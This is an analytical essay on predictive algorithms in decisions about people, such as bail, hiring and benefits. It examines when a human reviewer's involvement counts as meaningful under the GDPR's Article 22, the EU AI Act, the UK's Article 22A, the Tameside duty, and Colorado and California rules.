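In one example, the fictional American state of West Dakota abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses any teenager who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licences, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who are refused a licence can't find out why.

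The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers choose an outcome they can measure, and the system learns the rule that best predicts it.
2. Predicting that outcome is not the same as deciding well, because of seven recurring flaws.
3. The flaws come from the method itself, so removing them means giving up much of what made it attractive, such as its low cost.
4. Whoever wants to use such a system should therefore have to justify it, and until they do we should presume that it is illegitimate.

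The table shows what the ideal reviewer could do about each of the seven flaws. The examples come from Wang and colleagues, but the last column is an inference.

| Flaw | Example | Could the ideal reviewer repair it in a single case? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra teaching won't keep her | Yes, if she learns the reason |
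| The measured outcome is not the one that matters | A health company's tool predicted patients' costs instead of their needs | Yes, for patients whose files reach her |
| The people differ from those in the training data | Some places that used the Public Safety Assessment had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its data | Partly, if she has local statistics |
| People's lives are hard to predict | A model with two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 | No |
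| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones | No |
| People can't contest the result | Families in Allegheny County did not know that a fault had changed their scores | Yes, by hearing them |
| People adapt to the test | COMPAS asks defendants whether "a hungry person has a right to steal" | Sometimes, if she can tell who is lying |

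The difference in error rates is partly arithmetic. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 300 will reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 will. The flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 60 per cent of flagged people reoffend, and it catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who won't reoffend (40 per cent) and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10 per cent). The ideal reviewer doesn't know who these people are, so she could equalise their chances of a wrong flag only by holding the two groups to different standards.

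Wang and colleagues accept that their critique applies less strongly to a system that departs from their definition, for instance because a person treats the score as one factor among several. In AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* (2022), two of the same researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are blunter about human oversight. They write that vendors promise full automation, then point to the small print requiring a human decision when a tool fails. Officials in Toronto used a tool to predict when beaches would be safe for swimming, and it left beaches open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. The officials said a human always made the final decision, but didn't answer questions about how often anyone had overruled the tool.

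A reviewer in Toronto could have caught the mistakes by having the water tested every day, which was the city's earlier and more accurate method. The prediction would then have been unnecessary. The same may be true of many decisions about people. A reviewer's approval adds nothing to the forecast unless she has evidence about the person, and if that evidence is good, she can decide on it instead.

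Defenders of prediction can reply that every alternative also generalises. An age limit of 16 excludes careful 15-year-olds because of how other 15-year-olds behave. Rules that officials write by hand can also fail to serve their purpose. Barocas and colleagues cite research on American housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households with particularly high rents and rarely explained why. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative would avoid its flaws without causing other serious harm.

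This reply is right about accuracy, but an age limit has other merits. Everyone knows the rule, voters can argue about it, and a 15-year-old only has to wait a year. In West Dakota, a teenager whose neighbourhood counts against them might wait much longer without knowing what to change.

The evidence better supports a burden of proof than a general ban. Wang and colleagues chose eight of 47 systems because they were consequential and well documented, but the evidence for many of the flaws in those eight was only partial or circumstantial. In the abstract of the published version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) say that the method fails on its own terms and no longer call it "presumptively illegitimate".

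### Judges who could be judged

Better predictions would weaken that argument, but not the one that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They start from the idea that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, so a verdict is a form of self-rule. A machine can't stand trial, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They conclude that people should keep some judgments for themselves even if machines would make them better.

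The later defence *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) adds that this openness to judgment makes mercy possible. It describes mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

A signature meets this argument's requirement only if the person who signs has made the judgment. A judge who approves a computer's verdict without thinking hasn't judged anyone, even though she could herself stand trial. The ideal reviewer, who works through the case and could decide either way, would meet the requirement. The argument therefore counts against rubber-stamping and full automation, but not against a judge using a score she has properly weighed.

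Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that employers use automated personality screening mostly for jobs such as shop and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build it. Levesque (2024) calls elites' exemption from such systems "analog privilege". A manager who chooses a screening tool but will never face it has less reason to worry about how it treats people, and adding a human reviewer at the end doesn't change that.

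Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters only because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things another way. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from being careless about people they will never resemble, strict rules and public testing might serve that purpose for an AI judge.

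Human decision-makers often fail the role-reversibility test too. A Home Office caseworker with a British passport will never have to claim asylum in Britain, but few people would say this disqualifies her from deciding asylum claims. Role-reversibility is more convincing as a reason to keep human judgment where mercy or public condemnation is at stake, as in a criminal trial, than as a condition for every official decision, including tax assessments.

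### Reasons about a person's own conduct

The dignity argument is less concerned with who decides than with what the decision rests on:

1. An authority that imposes a serious burden on a person owes her a reason that she can understand and dispute.
2. If the burden treats her as a wrongdoer, the reason must concern something she did or could control.
3. A forecast based on other people's behaviour, or on traits she can't change, is not such a reason.
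4. The burden is therefore unjustified even if the forecast is accurate, and a reviewer can't supply the missing reason.

The second step reflects how we ordinarily blame people. If someone knocks a vase out of your hands because a third person pushed him, you blame the third person. Barocas and colleagues point out that many American states limit how much weight car insurers may give to events such as the death of a spouse or child, even though these events may make a claim more likely. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) make the related demand that predictions used to help allocate social goods be able to serve as public reasons, meaning reasons that people broadly accept as a plausible basis for action.

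A decision may lack a stated reason only because nobody looked for one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for a tool that reads the transcript and evidence in an unemployment benefit case and recommends a ruling. A human referee then signs or revises it, and the work is supposed to take five minutes instead of three hours. After five minutes, the referee may not be able to defend the ruling. But the evidence may well contain a good reason for it, such as proof that the claimant resigned, and the ideal reviewer would find it.

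With a bail score, there may be no such reason. The ideal reviewer can explain the score to a defendant clearly and politely, but may not be able to name anything he has done that distinguishes him from people with the same score who stayed out of trouble.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom Barocas and colleagues discuss, objects that no judgment of a person is fully individual. An insurer charges the owner of a red sports car more because other drivers of such cars have more accidents. If she fits a device that records her driving to prove her skill, the insurer still has to compare her recordings with those of other drivers, so treating her as an individual can only mean using more facts about her.

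Schauer is right that nobody can avoid generalising, but some facts are still better reasons for a decision than others. A driver who pays more for insurance because she brakes too hard can learn to brake gently, but if she pays more because her husband has died, she can do nothing about it.

Quarantine is a harder case for the dignity argument. A state may isolate someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong. The second step allows this because quarantine doesn't treat the person as a wrongdoer, but defenders of bail detention can say the same about jailing a defendant before trial. The comparison is weak because a score can't show that a defendant is dangerous now in the way that a test can show that a patient is infectious now. Jailing a defendant before trial also resembles punishment, which we usually try to avoid in quarantine.

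Even someone who weighs only the harms of crime and jail has reason to doubt bail detention. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify such people. Hypothetical choices are a rough guide to how bad jail is for people, but courts that use risk scores have to put some value on a defendant's freedom, and they rarely state it.

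### The case against a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines possible grounds for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the worry that machines do not treat them as individuals. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq finds none of these justifications adequate. He suggests that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European version of the right, in Article 22 of the GDPR, has failed on all counts, including protecting dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

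Many people who prefer automated decisions add that human judgment is biased and opaque. A judge can't report exactly why she refused bail, so it seems unfair to demand this of a computer.

Barocas and colleagues reply that a machine should be compared with the institution whose work it takes over, not with one person's intuition. Banks, universities and welfare offices use written rules, records and appeals for important decisions because individual officials are opaque and biased, and the machine should meet the same demands. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that the case for machines does not fully take into account. Their point has some force against replacing a judge who hears a plea for leniency, but much less against replacing a Cigna doctor who signed refusals in batches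 without considering the cases.

Huq argues against the idea that a human decision is generally necessary, but this doesn't support the view that a human's approval is sufficient. A claimant who loses her benefit because of her birthplace has the same complaint whether a person or a machine applied the rule. A more accurate machine wouldn't give her a better decision either, because it would only find more people like her.

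### What the European Union forbids outright

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids some uses of AI altogether. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans correspond roughly to decisions that the ideal reviewer could not justify.

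The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Suppose a council uses unpaid library fines to decide who gets help with rent. A reviewer could check that every fine was real, but the fines would still be irrelevant to whether someone should get that help. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that information from a single point in time is not enough for the ban to apply, and that the score must have caused the bad treatment.

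Another ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A lender might use AI to find people desperate for money and press them to take ruinous loans. An employee who checked the AI's list of targets would make the scheme work better. The ban would not cover a benefits agency that wrongly stops a vulnerable person's money, because the agency is not trying to influence what she does.

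The Act also forbids systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police system that uses only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25*, the aim is to judge people on their actual behaviour, which is close to the dignity argument.

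In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" describes how a decision was made, so real human involvement can take a decision outside the article. But in the AI Act's ban on crime prediction, "solely" describes the evidence. An officer who merely approves a score based on someone's car and nationality has added no evidence, so her approval shouldn't make the score lawful.

This wording leaves a different gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not forbid crime prediction in general. The Act classes a police tool as high-risk if it assesses the risk of offending on other grounds as well as profiling, so police may use it under certain conditions. A tool that added a man's criminal record to his age and address would probably be in this class. His record is at least about his own conduct, but the forecast would still depend on what other people with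 similar records did.

### When a human assessment matters again

The ban on crime prediction exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime. The assessment must already rest on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if a witness has seen a man load stolen bicycles into a van, detectives may use AI to help them work out whether he belongs to a gang of thieves.

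This gives the human a sensible role. She starts with evidence about a past event instead of approving a forecast, so further evidence can prove her wrong, as with Detroit's false face match.

The European Commission's guidelines on the bans loosen the exception somewhat. According to Freshfields, they allow police to use AI to profile suspicious behaviour in a crowd if humans meaningfully review the output using objective and verifiable facts linked to the potentially criminal behaviour. In this example, the system picks somebody out before the officer looks for facts, though the Act requires an assessment "already" based on facts. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret "already" more literally.

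The order matters because a flag determines where officers look. If they watch 100 flagged people closely and ignore the other 10,000 in a station, nearly every theft they see will be by a flagged person, and the system will seem good at spotting thieves. The quality of the facts matters too. An officer who sees a flagged man take a phone from a stranger's bag has an objective fact, but if she notices only that he looks nervous, she is doing little more than restating the system's suspicion.

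### How regulators single out other uses

Most risky uses of AI are not on any list of bans, so regulators need criteria for deciding which ones require special care. Article 7(2) of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk category. Canada's federal government has departments fill in a questionnaire about each project. The percentage score from the answers places the project at one of four impact levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

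| Question | AI Act, Article 7(2) | Canada's impact levels |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the harm? | Its intensity, and how many people or which groups it affects | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible | Yes, along with how long it lasts |
| Do people depend on the outcome? | Yes, especially if they can't reasonably opt out | Not in the published description of the levels |
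| Is power unequal, or are people vulnerable? | Yes, for example because of status, knowledge, poverty or age | The questionnaire asks about vulnerable clients |
| Can a human override the system? | Yes, as one factor in the risk | The level determines the human's role |
| Could the rule justify the decision? | Purpose and benefits count, but there is no separate test of the rule | Not in the published description of the levels |

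Both lists give weight to whether the harm can be reversed, which matters to a claimant who can't wait eight weeks for an appeal. The European list accounts better for power, because its criteria of dependence and unequal power would distinguish an asylum seeker from a shopper even if a mistake cost them both the same amount.

Canada's approach is also better because its rules cover systems that support decisions as well as systems that make them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer, whereas a company might hope to escape Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

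In Canada, a human must make the final decision for projects that score at levels 3 and 4, while the system may decide alone at levels 1 and 2. In the EU, Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Regulators therefore look for people who depend on a decision, have little power and can't easily reverse it, and then require a reviewer. They require other safeguards too. Canadian projects at level 2 or above, for instance, need a review by outside experts or other peers, according to the official guide to peer review (Government of Canada, 2025). But while the criteria identify where a reviewer's mistakes would do the most harm, they give little indication of how well she would catch errors made by the system.

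Article 7(2) counts the possibility of an override in a system's favour, although providing that possibility takes little effort. Polish counsellors could override their software but hardly ever did. Canada's scoring can also give credit for safeguards that are only planned. If a project's planned safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, its impact score is reduced by 15 per cent. A project that scored 55 per cent would then fall below 50, moving from level 3 to level 2, and would no longer need a human to make the final decision.

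Neither set of criteria would reliably catch a rule that no reviewer could justify. A scheme like Robodebt would do badly on dependence, power and reversibility, but the remedy would be to have a caseworker confirm the averaged income. In Canada, no level requires a department to abandon a project, though a department needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, to run a system at level 4. The EU forbids some uses, but only those that legislators anticipated. It does not clearly forbid suspending benefits by birthplace, because that rule uses a single fact and does not rate people over time. A claimant would probably have to rely on discrimination law, which applied to such decisions long before they were automated.

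## How the law tells real human involvement from a nominal signature

Discrimination law applies to a decision whether or not a person signed it. But the strongest safeguards in data protection law cover only decisions that a system makes alone, so a company may escape them by adding a reviewer, even one who does nothing useful. A law can close this loophole by defining what a reviewer must do for the review to count, or by applying the safeguards whether or not a person reviews the decision.

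Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a job, and a tool scores and ranks them. A recruiter looks at the ranked list for two minutes, invites the first ten applicants to an interview and rejects the other 190 with a click. He could have opened any application and moved anyone up the list, but he opened none. The woman ranked 140th has the right diploma, but the tool failed to recognise it because it came from a foreign college. The recruiter spent an average of 0.6 seconds on each applicant, and probably spent most of the two minutes on the top ten.

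### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule against leaving a decision to a machine back to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A European directive generalised the rule in 1995, and since 2018 the rule has applied as Article 22 of the GDPR.

The decision must have significant effects, as in the SCHUFA case on credit scores. Losing a job opportunity can qualify, since the regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The employer would answer that the recruiter's click was human intervention.

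European data protection authorities anticipated this answer in their 2017 guidelines, which say human involvement has to be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Our recruiter had the authority and may well have had the competence, but he considered only the ranking.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, after Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how the system had reached its conclusions, which the GDPR entitles people to know when Article 22 applies. Uber replied that its risk staff had reviewed the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what its reviewers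 knew or were qualified to judge, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side.

The ruling did not require the drivers to prove that the human review was nominal, which they would have struggled to do because only Uber knew who its reviewers were and how they worked. The ruling fits the GDPR's general principle that an organisation must be able to show that it complies.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings,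 and persistently low ratings could end their work for the company.

This case was easier than the one in Amsterdam. Software deactivated the accounts "with no human review at all" (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*), so the authority did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. A company could take this to mean that it only needs to hire someone to approve decisions without examining them. Uber has appealed against the fine.

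The employer would probably lose under the Amsterdam court's approach. It would then need an exception to Article 22, probably the one for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. According to the 2017 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to shortlist candidates automatically. An employer with 200 applications would find it harder to argue that nobody could have read them.

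Even with an exception, the employer would owe the applicant a human review if she asked for one. But first she has to find out that a tool ranked her. She can ask the employer what it did with her data, though most people who receive a polite rejection never do. The answer should now be more useful than before. Rijo describes a February 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to keep something secret must put its claim to a court or the data protection authority instead of refusing to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. A similar explanation from the employer might tell the applicant that the tool had counted her as having no diploma.

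### The plan to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The present article sets out a right with exceptions, whereas the new version would state that a decision may be solely automated if it falls under one of those exceptions.

In principle, the two wordings allow the same decisions, but the order could matter in a doubtful case because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The more important change concerns contracts. At present, someone can object that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it. The Commission wants to write into the law that this makes no difference. The employer with 200 applications could then argue that it needed a quick decision to hire somebody, and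 showing that a recruiter had been available would not defeat the argument.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the European Union, at first seemed to reject the Commission's changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed their apparent removal from a compromise text. By May a version of them had returned. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again phrased Article 22 as a right, but its preamble kept the point that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made. The Council's draft negotiating mandate of June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has much the same wording.

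The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. Final negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. In late November the responsible commissioner was still presenting the package as work in progress and insisting that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

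Businesses can reasonably argue for the change on the grounds that a rule forbidding automation whenever a person could do the work encourages companies to employ someone who only appears to do it. If the employer could automate rejections openly, it would have less reason to pretend, and the applicant would at least have the right to have a person look at her case. But she would get that only if she asked for it after the machine had rejected her. The existing rule gives the employer some reason to have a person read her application in the first place.

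### What the AI Act asks of those who build and use a tool

The EU's AI Act classes tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, among others, as high-risk, and regulates how companies build and use them whether or not the decisions are solely automated. A provider can avoid this classification by showing that its tool does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. But a tool that profiles people can never qualify for this exemption. A tool that scores applicants on their suitability profiles them, so the employer can't take it out of the Act by having somebody approve the ranking.

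Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the tool or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
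- stop the tool.

The provider builds some of these measures into the tool and leaves others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

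In the recruitment case, the provider may have done everything the Act requires. Its tool shows why each applicant got her score, warns of its limits and has a button for moving people up the list. The employer's position is weaker, because a recruiter with two minutes for 200 people doesn't have enough time to oversee the tool, and "necessary support" could reasonably include time. But the Act sets no minimum, and Article 14 mostly lists things a reviewer must be *able* to do, so a recruiter who could open every application but never opens one still has all the listed abilities.

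Article 86 of the Act gives the applicant a more definite right. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the part the system played. The decision need not be solely automated, so she keeps this right even if the recruiter's click deprives her of the safeguards of Article 22.

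She may have to wait for much of this protection. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. People who applied for jobs during the delay were still subject to the tools.

### Britain and the rejected candidates

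Britain moved away from the European default in February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. A company may now make significant decisions automatically if it applies safeguards, with stricter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards still don't apply to decisions with real human involvement, so the new law needed a test for it. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count.

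The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, explains how it interprets this test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. The reviewer must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The reviewer must also consider whether the system's result is right before applying it. People who chose the tool's settings don't count as reviewers, because they did that work long before anyone applied and so couldn't have changed the outcome for a particular candidate.

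Most of the employers the regulator questioned thought their tools only supported decisions. They asked hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and pick candidates by hand. The regulator concluded that in practice these employers were often making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications concentrated on high scorers, and the employers could not consistently show how they prevented the scores from determining the outcome for other applicants. The evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers.

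One of the regulator's examples resembles the two-minute review. A tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but she reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. It judges human involvement separately for each person, so a single list can contain both solely automated decisions and decisions with real human involvement. In our case, the decisions to invite ten people to interview might have counted as human if the recruiter had read their applications, but the decision about the woman in 140th place was automated.

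This is better than asking whether the recruitment process as a whole involves a human. Care taken over the successful candidates does not help the unsuccessful ones, who are the people with reason to complain.

The employer can respond by arranging a proper review of each candidate, or by admitting that its decisions are automated and applying the safeguards. If the recruiter spends five minutes on every application, he needs almost 17 hours. If the employer rejects people automatically and 5 per cent of the 190 ask for a human review, he needs about two and a half hours to read some ten applications for 15 minutes each.

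Suppose 20 of the 190 deserved an interview and were no more likely to complain than the others. A careful recruiter might find most of them, while the safeguards would bring only one to the recruiter's attention. An employer could still call this fair, because applicants get a quick answer and an honest account of how it was reached. Civil liberties groups can reply that the law has allowed the cheaper option and left applicants to find its mistakes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more in areas such as welfare, where the people with the best complaints are the least likely to make them.

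The regulator cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and staffing professionals in which 37 per cent said they fully automated rejections. Some employers may therefore need to add safeguards rather than reviewers. When the regulator published its findings, its general guidance on the new articles was still a draft under consultation, and it had not yet issued its recruitment guidance.

The British test is also narrower than European law in one respect. In another of the regulator's examples, a tool ranks candidates by their interview answers, and a recruiter reviews every score, answer and CV before deciding. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement, so the safeguards don't apply. In the EU, after the SCHUFA ruling, the company that produced the scores might still be held responsible for them, even if the recruiter read the files carefully, if he nearly always followed the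 scores.

The recruiter with two minutes would also fall short of what Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights expects of a reviewer. He was not informed, since he knew nothing about the woman in 140th place except her position. His independence would be in doubt if his manager measured how quickly he filled vacancies.

The committee also complained that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. An employer that buys a ranking tool may be unable to tell that it misreads foreign diplomas, and the recruiter is even less likely to know. The committee wants a new regulator and thinks responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its recommendations are not binding, and ministers have not committed to any of them.

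### The duty to inquire

British public authorities must also ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information they need to answer it, whether or not a decision is automated. This is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case in which Lord Diplock said courts should apply that test to a minister's decision. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled for Tameside council in its dispute with the education secretary over the council's plans for selective schools.

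Judges apply this duty with some restraint. The official decides how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough.

A private employer doesn't owe applicants this duty. But suppose a council uses the same kind of tool to rank 200 households for 10 hardship grants, and an official approves the ranking in two minutes. The household ranked 140th could argue that the official asked who was at the top of the list, when the council's policy required him to ask who was in greatest need. To answer that question, he would have needed to learn at least what the score measured and how often it was wrong. If a family had written to say that their boiler had broken, and the tool couldn't process letters, he would also have needed to read the letter.

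The duty to inquire applies even to officials who would pass the other tests. An official who spends ten minutes on each file and is free to reject the ranking is clearly involved in the decision. But if he has never asked whether the tool accounts for disability, he may still lack information that a reasonable official would want, and he can't get it by looking at the score for longer.

Its weakness is that the household has to bring the case. It must usually do so within three months, may need a lawyer, and has to persuade a judge that the inquiry was so thin that it was unreasonable. A council can defend itself by saying that officials have always relied on summaries and recommendations from their staff, a practice courts accept. If the household wins, the judge will normally tell the council to decide again, and the official may then read the letter and still refuse the grant for a good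 reason.

### Colorado's presumption and California's definition

Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, can apply when a system's output influences a decision about somebody, even if a person formally makes that decision. Influence is hard to prove because it happens inside the reviewer's head, so rules the state adopted in November 2026 presume that a score influenced the decision if the reviewer saw it.

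The presumption fits the evidence that people misjudge how much they rely on advice. The recruiter might sincerely say that he made up his own mind about the 200 applicants. Under the presumption, the woman in 140th place doesn't have to disprove this, and the employer has to provide better evidence than the recruiter's word.

Good evidence would be a record that the recruiter had read the applications and written down his choices before he opened the ranking. An employer that wanted to avoid being covered by the law might therefore introduce the same procedure that researchers recommend for reducing automation bias. It might also hide the scores from its recruiters, which is less clearly an improvement. If the tool deletes the lowest 150 applications before the recruiter sees any, no score has influenced him, but the tool has still prevented him from reading about the foreign diploma. The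 presumption concerns only what the reviewer saw, so the state would have to examine the tool's actual influence to catch that case.

Businesses can fairly object that a presumption covers too much. If a manager glances at a score, thinks it absurd and ignores it, the tool has done no harm, yet her employer may have to prove this or comply with rules written for more dangerous uses. Small firms may give up tools that help them read applications more consistently. The objection is stronger for a firm that hires two people a year than for one that rejects thousands of applicants, but neither would find it very hard to record why the manager disagreed.

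California's privacy regulator narrowed its test for automated decisions before finalising the rules in July 2025. Earlier drafts covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. Business groups said this would be very expensive and would cover ordinary software. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Consumer and labour groups criticised the change as an invitation to add a nominal reviewer. Rijo reports that the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

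The final text tries to exclude nominal reviewers. A human counts as involved only if she meets all three conditions: she knows how to interpret the system's output, she reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and she has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are stricter than the abilities listed in the AI Act because they describe what the reviewer actually does. The recruiter meets the last condition and perhaps the first, but he fails the second because he looked at no other information.

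The employer would therefore have to tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool and explain on request how the tool affected the result. In some cases it would also have to let them opt out or appeal to a person, though there are exceptions for hiring. If the reviewer had read every application and then followed the ranking exactly, these rules would not apply, but Colorado law would still presume that the score had influenced him.

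Dismissal can do more damage than a missed interview, and California's SB 947 addresses it separately. The bill, which follows an earlier one that the governor vetoed in October 2025, is meant to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss a worker. It would not help the 200 applicants. But suppose a delivery company ranked its drivers by speed and a manager dismissed the slowest five after looking at the list for two minutes. His signature should not be enough if he never asked why they were slow, since one of them may have had the route with the most stairs.

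Unions would prefer such a rule to a right of appeal, because a worker who wins her job back after two months has still lost two months' wages. Employers reply that they already have to justify many dismissals and that another procedure will delay action against somebody dangerous. A rule can address the risk of delay by letting a company suspend a worker on full pay while a person investigates.

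### Who has to prove what

The table applies each test to the rejection of the woman in 140th place, except the duty to inquire, which it applies to the household that missed a grant.

| Law | What it asks | Likely answer | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Was the review more than a token? | No, so the decision was solely automated | The employer must show real involvement |
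| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Could a competent person with authority and support oversee the tool? | The tool may pass, but the employer's arrangements are doubtful | The provider and the employer, each for its own duties |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Was a human meaningfully involved in this person's rejection? | No, so the safeguards apply | The employer must show real involvement |
| British duty to inquire | Could a reasonable authority have thought it knew enough? | Probably not | The household must show that the inquiry was inadequate |
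| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Did the tool's output influence the decision? | Yes, by presumption | The employer must show that it did not |
| California's privacy rules | Did the reviewer understand the output, analyse it with other information and have power to change the result? | No, because he looked at nothing else | The employer needs evidence of all three if the regulator investigates |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has kept records. If the employer's software logged that the recruiter spent two minutes on the list and opened no applications, his review would fail nearly every test, whoever had to prove the facts. If it logged nothing, an employer that has to prove real involvement has little to offer except the recruiter's recollection. Without records, a household that has to prove an inadequate inquiry may be unable to show even that the official hurried. A law that puts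 the burden on the person affected therefore rewards an organisation for not measuring how its staff review decisions.

Putting the burden on the organisation also has a drawback. Recruiters who must record their reasoning may spend their time producing records. An employer could require them to open each application for at least 90 seconds and write a sentence about it, and a recruiter with 200 applications could meet both requirements while paying little attention to them. Civil-society groups have good reason to distrust such logs, and employers are right that a regulator who demands more detailed ones will add work without necessarily adding judgment.

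Regulators can check results as well as logs. If the employer has filled 50 vacancies with the tool and no recruiter has ever invited an applicant from below 20th place, the ranking has in effect decided who gets an interview, whatever the staff wrote down. The invitations may still have been right, since the tool may rank people very well. But a rejected applicant needs to examine the ranking rather than the recruiter's sentence about her.

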